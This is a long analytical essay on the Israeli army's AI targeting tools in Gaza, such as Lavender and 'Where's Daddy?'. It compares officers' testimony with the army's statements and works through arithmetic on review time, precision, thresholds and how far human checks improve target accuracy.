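Lavender produced names, but the army also needed locations to bomb. The sources said that several programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", tracked marked people and sent an alert when one of them entered his home, and that an officer then marked the house for bombing. Officers could enter hundreds of names at a time. One source said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative.

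An alert could be out of date by the time the bomb fell. One officer described a man whom the system placed at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., after he had moved his own family elsewhere. Two other families with children were in the building. Three of the sources said they had witnessed a strike on a family's home when the intended target was not there.

The army also set limits on how many civilians a strike could kill. Two sources said that in the first weeks it allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. B. said the limit was 15 in the first week, fell to five, and then rose again. For a few senior commanders, the army allowed more than 100. The sources said it had previously not authorised any civilian deaths when assassinating a low-ranking militant. Abraham compares this with the American campaign against Islamic State, where General Peter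 Gersten said the number of civilian deaths allowed for a low-level commander was typically zero.

Software supplied the estimate that officers compared with the limit. It took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents thought to have left. A house with ten pre-war residents in a half-evacuated neighbourhood counted as five people. The sources said the army no longer watched the houses to check these estimates, and one recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding there.

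This is hard to reconcile with the first investigation, in which a source said, "We know exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home." Part of the explanation may be that the file always contained a number, whether or not it was accurate. The number would have become much less reliable once more than a million people were on the move.

Much of what shocked readers about Lavender was policy set by people. They decided that every member of Hamas's military wing was a legitimate target for assassination at home, whatever his rank. They also set the limits on civilian deaths and, according to three sources, chose unguided bombs for junior targets to save the expensive ones. An army using paper files could have made the same decisions, but it couldn't have applied them to tens of thousands of people. Establishing that one person was a senior militant, and where he lived, used to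 take a long investigation, and earlier lists had contained only a few dozen names. B. said that Israel hadn't routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and didn't know who they were. Under the old rules, the people Lavender listed would have been leads to investigate, but the new rules allowed the army to bomb their homes after very little checking.

The army built some of its policy into the tools, so policy and software aren't fully separate. A. said officers bombed people at home as a first option because it was easier, and that the system "is built to look for them in these situations".

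### What the officers said about how it felt

The most direct testimony for a moral buffer is two remarks that Abraham's article attributes to B. One is that the officer had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The other is about choosing targets when everyone in the room had lost people on 7 October: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza* (2024) attributes the remarks to two different officers, which makes the evidence look broader than it is.

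In the first remark, B. describes rubber-stamping. He thought his check made almost no difference to who died. Someone who believes that may well stop feeling that the decision is his, but B. did not say this happened to him. He talked about his usefulness, then about the time the procedure saved.

The second remark comes closer to Cummings's idea, but it can be read in two ways. B. had just explained that he trusted a statistical mechanism much more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have meant that the machine took over a part of the killing that he would have found hard to do himself, which would be a moral buffer. Or he may have meant that he could approve the names with a clearer conscience because a grieving man hadn't picked them, which would be an understandable reason for trust in a unit whose atmosphere he called "painful and vindictive". The word "easier"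 fits the first reading better, but the sentences before it support the second, and he may have meant both.

B. could still be troubled by a strike. He recalled one on 2 December against a battalion commander in Shuja'iya, a district of Gaza City, that he and his colleagues knew beforehand would kill more than 100 civilians. He called it psychologically unusual and said it crossed a red line. He knew who the target was and roughly how many people would die, so a moral buffer would explain why this strike troubled him more than the routine entries did. The number of deaths would also explain it.

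Another officer, C., had used several of the automated programs. He said that when an attack on a junior target fell through, you didn't care and moved on, because another 36,000 were waiting. The source who added 1,200 people to the tracking system said it had made sense to him at the time and seemed "a serious decision" only in retrospect. This may be the best evidence in either investigation for a weakened sense of responsibility during the work itself, because he was comparing how the act felt then with how it felt later. Nobody had ordered him to do it, so he can't have thought he was merely following instructions.

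What officers learned after a strike also affected how responsible they felt. In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence checked after an assassination whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him. The sources said the army dropped this check for junior targets to save time. The officer who told Abraham about the 3 a.m. strike did find out what had happened, and said this was why he wanted to speak. His sense of responsibility seems to have come back once he knew the result, although people who agree to talk to a journalist are presumably more troubled than most.

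One source in the first investigation, however, held people responsible, and evidently not the files or the software. When a three-year-old girl dies at home in Gaza, the source said, it is because someone in the army decided that the attack was worth her death.

Anger, pressure and permissive orders could also explain the testimony. A. and D. both used the word "revenge" to describe the bombing or the mood behind it. Officers were under pressure to deliver targets, and the army had told them that killing up to 20 civilians alongside a junior militant was acceptable. Angry people with permissive orders can kill without much hesitation even without software. None of the six compared his feelings with those of someone who had chosen junior targets by hand under the same orders, and such a person may not have existed.

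### The army's reply

Israel didn't deny that Lavender exists. UPI (2024) reported that an army spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, publicly defended the use of Lavender on 7 April, four days after the second investigation appeared. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) gave its fullest early answer in a statement to The Guardian, which had also published Abraham's findings.

In its answer, the army said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives "or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It said that what the newspaper called a system was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and was "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". According to the army, such tools help analysts, who must under its directives examine each proposed target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international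 law and the army's own further restrictions.

The army also said that a member of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, is a lawful target, and that its policy on this had not changed during the war. It said its procedures require an assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each individual target, not by category, and that it does not strike when the expected harm is excessive. According to the army, commanders judge whether the harm would be excessive from what they know before the strike, so the results alone do not show that the decision was wrong.

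The army said that unguided bombs are standard in developed militaries, that its aircraft calculate a release point to make them accurate, and that the clear majority of the munitions it used were precision-guided. It blamed Hamas for placing its fighters and equipment in homes, hospitals, mosques and schools. Abraham's six sources agreed to some extent that Hamas does this. The army rejected outright any claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

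A longer paper by the IDF (2024), *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, followed on 18 June. Its current version, which the army last updated in October 2026, describes the Gospel as a tool that fuses data from different sources and suggests that an analyst look more closely at certain physical objects. The analyst has to examine the basis for the suggestion and whether it is valid. The paper describes Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups. The army says that it regularly updates the database and verifies the data, and that a person's presence in it cannot be the sole basis for identifying him as a target.

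The paper describes several stages of human decision-making. A trained and authorised analyst identifies the target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after hearing from other professionals and considering legal and humanitarian factors. Before the attack, the army must also take feasible precautions and assess whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate.

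The army says the officers who identify targets are not the ones who decide to strike them. It presents this separation as a safeguard. The separation may well be one, but dividing the decision can also create a moral buffer.

The army defends the tools by arguing that Hamas has tens of thousands of militants who hide among civilians, and that no analyst could search so much material by hand. Software that shows the analyst the relevant reports should make the analysis better informed and less prone to error. This is a reasonable argument for a search tool, but it depends on the analyst reading what the search finds, which B. said was not required.

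### Where the accounts conflict

Elliott thinks the two sides are easy to reconcile because the army is describing what the tools were for and how targeting is supposed to work, while the officers are describing what people did in the first weeks of a war that had caught them by surprise. Much of the army's reply does describe what directives require. An officer who approved a name after 20 seconds could have been breaking a directive or following an order that overrode it. Elliott also notes that the army did not explicitly deny the 20 seconds. Neither the statement nor the June paper mentions the 37,000, the sample check or "Where's Daddy?", but armies seldom discuss such details, so these omissions are weak evidence.

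Elliott's reading is less convincing on what Lavender is. The officers said that Lavender rates how likely a person is to be a militant, and the army denied using any AI that tries to predict this. Those statements can't both be true of the same software at the same time. Elliott treats the descriptions as compatible because a database can contain a layer of people who match criteria that somebody has set. The army's denial is harder to accept because "Col. Yoav" had told an audience in 2023 that his unit's machine found Hamas missile squad commanders during the 2021 war by making this kind of prediction. He may have been talking about a different program, or one the army had retired by April 2024, but the army didn't say so.

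The emphasis in the army's descriptions of the Gospel has also changed a great deal. In November 2023 the army advertised automatic tools that produced targets quickly, but in the later paper it says the tools do not "select or generate targets on their own". The words "on their own" allow both statements to be true.

The 20 seconds were not the only human attention a strike received, and later review could reconcile that figure with the army's account. Elliott cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who say that the software's recommendations are only a very preliminary step, after which legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers examine them in a "target room". According to Mimran, they sometimes send recommendations back. B. also said that after he had confirmed that the target was a man, permission to bomb was still "subject to an examination of collateral damage".

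A second review would support the army's account only if somebody checked again whether Lavender had identified the right person. Counting the civilians in a house can stop a strike that would kill too many of them, but it can't reveal that the target is a civil defence worker. The June paper says an intelligence officer must approve each identification, while the sources said there was no mechanism for detecting a civilian man marked by mistake. This is the most important factual dispute between the two sides. A. and B. both served in target operation rooms, so they should have known what was done there, but they might not have seen a check carried out elsewhere.

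Elliott doubts that lawyers could have carried out a careful later review. The air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in about the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Mimran estimated that at most 50 lawyers served the command responsible for Gaza, and Elliott supposes that perhaps ten were reviewing targets at any one time. But with ten lawyers and 36 targets an hour, each lawyer would have nearly 17 minutes per target, which is 50 times as long as B.'s check. The army spokesman's count of 2,687 targets over the first five days would allow about 27 minutes. Some of the targets were already in the bank, so part of the legal work may have been done years earlier. The arithmetic doesn't show that review was impossible, and it can't show whether any took place.

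A former military lawyer named Cox criticized Elliott's article in the comments beneath it. Cox had reviewed thousands of target files and said his reviews had sometimes prevented strikes that would have killed civilians. But he considered a lawyer's review of every file best practice when staffing allows, and thought the lack of it in a large war doesn't prove recklessness. He also warned against relying so heavily on anonymous sources, whose knowledge and motives outsiders can't judge. Elliott replied that many of the first week's targets were probably not urgent, so the army could have slowed down.

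Cox's warning about sources is fair, but it applies less to this testimony than to most. One of the six sources defended relying on Lavender for junior targets, and B. praised its record in the same interview in which he called himself a stamp of approval, so the witnesses were not all hostile. Several of their claims also made them look bad, and people don't usually invent claims like that.

The two sides also differ over civilian deaths. The army says it weighs each strike individually, while the officers described fixed limits that applied to every junior suspect, without weighing his importance against the harm. These accounts may be partly compatible. If the estimate for a house was 14 civilian deaths and the limit was 15, the army could call comparing the two an individual assessment, because the estimate was specific to that house. But the officer would have had no reason to ask whether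 killing this particular man justified those deaths.

Abraham's and the army's accounts of the munitions are compatible, because the army could have dropped only unguided bombs on junior militants while using mostly guided munitions overall. Abraham cites an American intelligence estimate, reported by CNN, that about 45 per cent of the air force's munitions in Gaza were unguided. Most were therefore guided, as the army said, though "clear majority" is a generous description of about 55 per cent.

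Outside organizations have also criticized the army's claim that the tools reduce errors. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools Israeli forces were using in Gaza, including the Gospel, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?", and concluded that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judged that the army had used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but cautioned that nobody can fully check the reported claims without access to the army's systems. Logs from those systems could show how long officers spent on each name and how often they rejected one, but the June paper gives no figure for either.

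## What a short check of a target can catch

### How much time a reviewer has

Nobody outside the Israeli army knows how long its officers usually spent on each name. Arithmetic does put a ceiling on what any reviewing staff can manage:

average review time ≤ reviewers × hours ÷ targets

The American operator who thought he could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven would have had at most 45 seconds for each, down from two minutes at his old rate of 30 an hour.

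Checking all 37,000 names that Lavender reportedly marked, at the 20 seconds per name that B. reported, would take about 206 hours. One officer could finish in 26 eight-hour days, and ten could finish in under three. These figures are illustrative, because no source said that anyone checked the whole list. Fifty officers working the same hours could have spent five minutes on each name and finished in about eight days. The army may not have had fifty officers available, but time was short partly because of decisions about staffing and pace.

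A high rate of decisions doesn't show that anyone hurried, because reviewers can work in parallel. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* converts the US Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour into one every 3.6 seconds, but that is the interval between decisions from the whole cell. The time each reviewer has depends on how many of the 20 people in the cell that Breaking Defense (2025) describes can approve targets, which the headcount alone doesn't show. Each reviewer would have 72 seconds per target if all 20 could approve them, and about seven if only two could.

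Some of the vetting may also have happened long before the strike. CSIS says US forces struck 1,000 or more targets on the first day of the war with Iran. That would leave a lone reviewer 86 seconds for each, but planners could have vetted many of the deliberate targets among them years earlier. Elliott makes the same allowance for rocket launch sites in Gaza that Israel already knew about, but argues that even these need a fresh estimate of civilian harm before a strike. That seems right, because an old file can establish what a building is used for but not who will be in it when it is struck.

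According to GZERO Media, Katrina Manson believes Maven's speed is eroding people's ability to cross-check its output. She may well be right, but nobody can confirm it without knowing how many reviewers there were and how many hours they worked.

### What people notice in a few seconds

Studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars give a rough idea of how quickly people can take in a scene. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a paper by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, draws on these studies to argue for a minimum delay before AI-recommended strikes. With less than about three seconds, the drivers couldn't build even a minimal picture of what was happening. Their understanding kept improving up to about seven seconds, after which extra time helped less.

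Twenty seconds is generous by that standard. But a driver can see the road, while an officer deciding whether a man is a militant may need to read intercepted messages that aren't on the screen. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer searches for cues that something is wrong. Too little viewing time or a badly designed display makes the cues harder to detect. More viewing time won't help if the display leaves a cue out.

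Participants in the closest military experiment had the cues they needed. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave 236 West Point cadets seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadets then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. They did so in 14 per cent of the tasks where they received advice, against 23 per cent for a comparison group of young people who had been to university.

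The researchers conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias, but the 14 per cent figure doesn't measure how many errors they caught, because it combines changes after good advice with changes after bad advice. The cadets also had less reason to change their minds because they were better at the task. In untimed practice they were right 77 per cent of the time, while the comparison group was right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. And the cadets committed to an answer before hearing the advice, whereas an officer working through a queue sees the recommendation first.

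Time pressure also has mixed effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after at least two weeks, with an AI's estimate in front of them. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' results overall, but wrong advice overturned a correct judgment at a rate of about 7 per cent. Under the time limit, this happened no more often, but the resulting errors were larger and the experts relied more on the AI. Earlier studies cited in the paper had conflicting results on whether hurried people rely more or less on automation.

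A faster review can also be more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, a 2026 study of court files in debt cases, found that people using an AI assistant that cited its evidence worked 24 to 34 per cent faster than people without it. They also made fewer errors, including 62 per cent fewer on one of the legal requirements. Presumably the assistant saved them from searching through the file. CSIS likewise says Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour, but its evidence covers speed and staffing, not mistakes. The court reviewers also had a file that contained the answer, which a targeting file may not.

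### What "90 per cent accurate" could mean

How much a reviewer needs to catch depends on how many of the recommendations are wrong. Lavender is usually described as 90 per cent accurate, which could mean several things. It could mean that 90 per cent of the people it flagged were militants, which is its precision. It could mean that it flagged 90 per cent of the militants, however many other people it flagged as well. Or it could mean that it classified 90 per cent of the whole population correctly, which software that flagged nobody would easily achieve when militants are rare.

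Fortune (2024) wrote that Israeli intelligence knew the system was "only 90% accurate in identifying militants", which could mean any of these things. Abraham is clearer, writing that the staff checked a sample of people Lavender had already marked. The result is therefore an estimate of precision and doesn't measure how many militants the software missed.

These meanings can give very different figures. Suppose a territory has 2.2 million people, 30,000 of them fighters, which is roughly the situation in Gaza. The software correctly flags 90 per cent of the fighters, or 27,000 people. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 2.17 million people, or 21,700. The list then has 48,700 names, and its precision is about 55 per cent.

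If the software instead classified 90 per cent of both fighters and non-fighters correctly, it would put 217,000 non-fighters on the list, and only one name in nine would be a fighter's. To reach 90 per cent precision while still finding 27,000 fighters, it could flag only 3,000 non-fighters, or about 0.14 per cent of them (one in 720). The rate must be this low because non-fighters outnumber fighters by 72 to one.

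Lavender's reported precision of 90 per cent would therefore be impressive if the check behind it was sound. Sampling error is a minor worry, because if the sample was 300 names, the true figure for the list was probably between about 87 and 93 per cent. What the staff counted as correct matters more, since Abraham describes the result partly as affiliation with Hamas. If one in five of the people they counted as correct worked for Hamas but didn't fight, the precision for fighters would be 72 per cent. A manual check can also repeat the software's mistakes if the staff rely on the same phone records.

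The confidence score on a single entry has a similar problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation imagines a naval officer who sees a score of 94 per cent and has no time to ask about the other 6 per cent. The score would mean that six in a hundred such recommendations are wrong only if testers had checked many recommendations with that score and found 94 per cent of them correct. Lavender's ratings may not have been probabilities. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as giving people risk scores and ranking them. A ranking can show that one man resembles known militants more than another does without showing how likely either man is to be a militant.

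### What a lower threshold does

Now suppose that a commander can choose among three thresholds for the software in the same territory. All the figures are invented.

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Names on the list | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18,000 | 400 | 18,400 | 98% |
| Middle | 27,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 90% |
| Low | 28,500 | 21,700 | 50,200 | 57% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 20,200 names, but only 1,500 of them are fighters. The average error rate for the whole list, 57 per cent, understates the rate among the new names, which is about 93 per cent. Real software might lose accuracy more gradually, but a larger share of the added names will usually still be wrong than of the names before them.

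On days when B. and his colleagues lowered Lavender's threshold, the reported 90 per cent accuracy rate would have been least likely to hold for the people they had just added.

The choice of threshold can matter more than the review. If reviewers caught half the wrong names on the low-threshold list, 10,850 would remain, more than three times as many as on the middle list with no review. RUSI warns that a low enough threshold could produce an effectively indiscriminate campaign, and suggests that human involvement matters most in setting it. In a footnote on Lavender, Kahn and colleagues say they think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of the system reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted. If so, the commanders made the important human decision before any officer opened an entry.

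### How much a review adds

Approval is evidence that a target is right only if the reviewer approves wrong targets less often than right ones. Suppose 90 of 100 recommended targets are right and the reviewer approves all 90. If the reviewer also approves 95 per cent of the wrong ones, the share of targets that are right rises from 90 per cent before review to 90.5 per cent after it. If the reviewer approves half of the wrong ones, the share rises to 94.7 per cent. To reach 99 per cent, the reviewer would have to catch about 91 per cent of the wrong ones.

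Before the review, the odds that a target is right are nine to one. Approval multiplies those odds by the approval rate for right targets divided by the approval rate for wrong ones. If the two rates are equal, the odds stay at nine to one, however long the review took. For example, a reviewer who rejects half the list at random makes the list shorter, but the remaining targets are no more likely to be right.

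On a long list, even a check that catches few errors can spare many people. At a precision of 90 per cent, a list of 37,000 names would include 3,700 wrong ones. A reviewer who rejected 5 per cent of the wrong names would spare 185 people, along with whoever lived with them, and one who rejected half would spare 1,850.

Real reviewers also reject some correct recommendations. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI system that evaluates videos of teaching, and planted errors among the system's judgments to see whether experts would notice. The experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct judgments. Rating a lesson is very different from approving a strike, but the figures can serve as an illustration. Applied to the 100 recommendations above, they would raise precision to about 93.5 per cent. The reviewer would reject nine right targets and four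 or five wrong ones, so about two-thirds of the rejections would be mistakes. A commander short of targets might conclude that the review was doing more harm than good, even though it had removed nearly half the errors.

The check of a target's sex that B. described can be judged the same way. All the militants in question were men, so the check should have passed every correct target, and its value depends entirely on what share of the mistaken targets were women. If 5 per cent were, the check raised precision from 90 to 90.5 per cent. If half were, it did as well as the reviewer who catches half the errors.

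Nobody has published the actual share, but the testimony suggests it is at the low end. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man". The check would catch this kind of mistake only if the phone had gone to a woman. It would also pass a male civil defence worker, or a man with the same name as a militant. One source said Lavender marked some minors, and a voice check might not catch a boy of 16.

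So 20 seconds may have been enough for the check B. was doing. Ten minutes of listening to the same recording would have changed almost nothing, while a minute checking who had the phone that week might have caught some of the most common errors. A longer review helps only if the officer uses it to look at something that could show the target is wrong, though critics of the 20 seconds are right that nobody could examine the intelligence in that time.

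### What records would show rubber-stamping

A low rejection rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is rubber-stamping, because the list may contain few errors, and a higher rate doesn't prove that the reviewer is careful. Suppose two reviewers each reject five of the same 100 recommendations, ten of which are wrong. The first rejects five wrong targets, which raises the share of approved targets that are correct from 90 to 94.7 per cent. The second rejects five correct targets and approves all ten wrong ones, which lowers that share to 89.5 per cent.

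Rejection rates are more useful when the quality of the list changes. On the invented lists above, a reviewer who approves every fighter and catches half the errors would reject 5 per cent of the names at the middle threshold and about 22 per cent at the low one. If the rejection rate stayed the same after the threshold dropped, that would be fairly strong evidence that nobody was really checking.

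Planted errors test the reviewer more directly. Somebody adds entries known to be wrong, counts how many the reviewer approves, and removes them before they can lead to a strike. The test needs quite a few planted errors, because a reviewer who catches ten out of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from roughly 27 to 73 per cent. The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. An officer who checked only that each target was male would catch every planted error if the entries were all women, but none if they were men who had borrowed a militant's phone.

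Developers' tests of the software can't replace a check of the target. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that such tests show little about how systems perform in hurried, hierarchical settings like military operations, or how people use them under stress.

An army could also review real decisions afterward. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the machine. This is the right place to look because any errors the reviewer missed are among the approvals. The auditors would need better evidence than the reviewer had, such as later intelligence or an investigation of who died, or they might miss the same errors.

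It is easier to disprove a careful review from time logs than to prove one. Nobody reads a ten-page file in four seconds, but an officer may leave an entry open for ten minutes without reading it. It would help to know whether the officer opened the underlying reports and spent longer on doubtful cases. For a deliberate target, the logs would also have to cover the earlier vetting, or a well-studied target could look like a snap decision.

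Some of these records may not exist. When the Pentagon was asked about civilian deaths in reportedly AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, it said it couldn't determine whether AI had played any part, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. Auditors need to know which targets came from software to work out how often people approved its mistakes.

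## What later reporting confirmed and what it left unsettled, 2024 to 2026

No logs of Israeli officers' reviews have become public, so later reporting on Gaza has relied mostly on further interviews. The two largest investigations appeared in December 2024. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), in the New York Times, drew on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. The Washington Post's investigation, which the NZ Herald republished, used documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the software.

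Most of these people spoke anonymously. Some may also have spoken to Abraham for +972 Magazine, so the same witness could appear in more than one of the three reports.

### The tools and their output

The army has described the tools, so their existence is now beyond reasonable doubt. Human Rights Watch added some evidence that didn't depend on witnesses. In May 2024 its researchers found data, apparently posted by mistake, in the source code of the army's evacuation website. For each of 620 blocks of Gaza, the data listed the army's presence, the number of attacks, the surnames of the largest families and population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. The organisation couldn't confirm what the army used the data for. It confirmed that the army had a tool that works like "Where's Daddy?", but said it could not document when or where the army used any of the tools. Its review therefore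 neither supports nor undermines the claims about hasty approval.

What Lavender does is less settled. Three people told the Post that it scored how likely each person was to be a militant, which Abraham's sources had also said and the army had denied. Citing 16 soldiers and officials, Kingsley describes it as one of several databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses, which is closer to the army's version.

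The evidence that software raised the number of proposed targets is nearly as good, and the army has never really disputed it. In November 2023 the army announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. Eleven officers and officials told Kingsley that the air force used up much of its prewar target bank within days, after which hundreds of intelligence officers used automated surveillance to find more. A former military leader told the Post that image recognition had cut a week's work to 30 minutes. But "helped" could mean anything from finding a target to confirming its coordinates. Nobody has published how many of the 12,000 targets people would have found without the software, so the size of the increase is unknown.

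The Post found that senior intelligence officers had argued for years before the war about whether more targets could mean worse ones. An internal audit found that some Arabic-language tools misunderstood slang. For example, Hamas members often used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the software couldn't distinguish the two meanings. These problems concern tools that process language, so they neither confirm nor refute the 90 per cent precision that Abraham reported for Lavender. The army told the newspaper that its tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process", but gave no figures that could be used to check this.

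### How much checking officers did

The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the army's target centre around the clock early in the war, and that they took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender. Even the shortest review was nine times as long as the 20 seconds that B. described to Abraham. The two accounts may concern different units or different steps, since an analyst could spend an hour on a name before another officer briefly gave it a final check.

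Other testimony in the same investigation is closer to B.'s. Two people said the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction, but reduced this to one at the start of the war. An intelligence officer said poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza Division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only check was whether the target was male. The same person didn't object to cutting the work in half, "because it's war", but said officers sometimes cut all of it.

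Kingsley also found that the amount of checking varied from unit to unit, citing at least eight officers. Three officers said that some units treated a person as a confirmed militant if he was simply listed in Lavender. Other units confirmed someone only after officers overheard him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. The army denied that relying on Lavender alone was its policy, and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who did so.

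Witnesses in three investigations give good support to the claim that some officers approved people as targets after a token check. Only B. gave the figure of 20 seconds. The army's statement about policy could still be true, but its statement about superiors is harder to reconcile with the account of strikes that went ahead without corroboration.

The evidence contradicts the broader claim that officers throughout the army gave targets only seconds. Elite units had more time to look for senior commanders, and others concentrated on rocket launchers and ammunition stores. But Kingsley's sources said that most intelligence units, especially those in the infantry divisions, had very little time and were mainly trying to locate tens of thousands of low-ranking militants. Most people on the list could therefore have been reviewed hastily even if most officers didn't work that way. Only a count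 of targets and review times by unit could show whether most reviews were hasty.

A shortage of staff doesn't fully explain the haste. If 100 of the target centre's 300 soldiers were on duty at any moment and half of them only vetted targets, they would have had 1,200 working hours a day for vetting. The army struck about 430 targets a day in the first five weeks, which allows nearly three hours for each. The shift pattern is a guess, and the staff must have looked at many targets that the army didn't strike. Even so, commanders seem to have had some choice about how to use the staff's time.

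### What a list of dead fighters can show

In August 2025 +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian published figures from an Israeli intelligence database of named militants. According to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, the database listed 47,653 people as active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. By May 2025 the army believed it had killed about 8,900 of them, including 1,570 listed as probably dead. Gaza's health ministry had counted 53,000 deaths, so named militants made up about 17 per cent of the dead, and the report treated the other 83 per cent as civilians.

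The reporters obtained the totals but not the names. Their sources said the database omitted fighters whom the army had killed but couldn't identify. If there were 5,000 such fighters, the civilian share would fall to about 74 per cent. Deaths missing from the ministry's count could raise it again. The army confirmed that the database existed and at first didn't dispute the figures. Three weeks later it asked to "rephrase" its reply and called the figures incorrect, without giving correct ones.

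The database is evidence about who died, and it contradicts the Israeli government's claims of one or two civilian deaths for each militant. It contains nothing about how long anyone reviewed a target, and the civilian share of deaths doesn't show this either, because it also depends on how many other people each strike kills. If every strike killed one fighter and five civilians, the share would be 83 per cent even if the army had studied each target for a week and identified every fighter correctly. The share could be much lower for an army that reviewed targets carelessly but bombed people who were alone. The overall toll also includes people killed by ground troops, and the published totals don't separate strikes that began with a software recommendation from other strikes.

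The army could test Lavender by comparing the names it marked in 2023 with the database's list of militants, which +972 Magazine says is based on the groups' own internal documents. This would give a better estimate of precision than the early sample of several hundred, provided nobody used Lavender to compile the list. The reporters couldn't verify the captured documents, and nobody has published such a comparison.

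### Whether software or policy caused the deaths

Later reporting most clearly confirmed Abraham's account of the rules on civilian casualties, the part that had least to do with software. Kingsley reported that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, the military leadership authorised mid-ranking officers to attack even the lowest-ranking fighters and to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars, officers had often needed to conclude that no civilians would be hurt, and could only rarely risk ten or more. The newspaper's reporters reviewed military records and verified the orders with officers who knew them, so this claim doesn't depend only on memory. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed, but said they remained lawful and reflected the scale of Hamas's attack, its tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians.

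Two strikes on the same man show how much the rules mattered. In August 2014 the army targeted Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad. Officers telephoned neighbours, then dropped a small projectile on the house as a warning, and he and everyone else escaped. On 10 October 2023 an aircraft dropped a one-ton guided bomb without warning on his siblings' home while he was visiting. The bomb killed him and 20 members of his family, the youngest a two-month-old boy. Software may have helped to find him that evening, but Israel had known who he was for at least nine years and didn't need a software score to make him a target. The army could reply that its warnings in 2014 had let a commander get away.

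Software may have contributed more to other deaths, through its estimates of civilian harm. On 16 November 2023 a strike hit a house on the edge of Gaza City where 52 people were sheltering, and two survivors counted at least 42 dead. The army said it had been aiming at a tunnel, so nobody had misidentified a militant. According to Kingsley, the army's usual model would have predicted only a handful of people in the house, because it estimated occupancy from phone use across the neighbourhood, which was mostly empty by then. American special operations officers began warning their Israeli counterparts about the model that month.

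A soldier who had to use a similar program on about 50 buildings told the Post that it showed a green light when estimated occupancy was 25 per cent or less, and that a commander then decided whether to bomb. The soldier objected that the program did not account for children without phones or for phones with flat batteries. It is hard to blame the software alone, because the calculation is simple enough to do on paper and commanders chose to rely on it.

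The best argument that AI mattered remains the speed and scale it allowed. *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) supports this with an exchange reported in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. About two days into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army didn't have that many approved targets. Ben Daniel argues that AI gave Israel's leaders the means to carry out the destruction they intended.

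But Netanyahu reportedly replied, "I don't care about targets", and told the army to bring down buildings. If that account is right, the need for approved targets was limiting the bombing, and software that produced them would have removed that limit. The account also suggests that a government without the software might have pushed the army to drop the requirement instead.

Part of the difficulty is that the rules and the software multiply each other's effects. In an invented example, an air force makes 50 strikes a day and kills two civilians in each, or 100 a day. New rules raise the deaths per strike to six, and new software raises the number of strikes to 150. Either change alone would bring the daily toll to 300. Together they bring it to 900, and 400 of the 800 additional deaths would not have happened without both. It is therefore a mistake to treat the software and the policy as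 competing explanations, and nothing in the reporting supports blaming the software rather than the policy.

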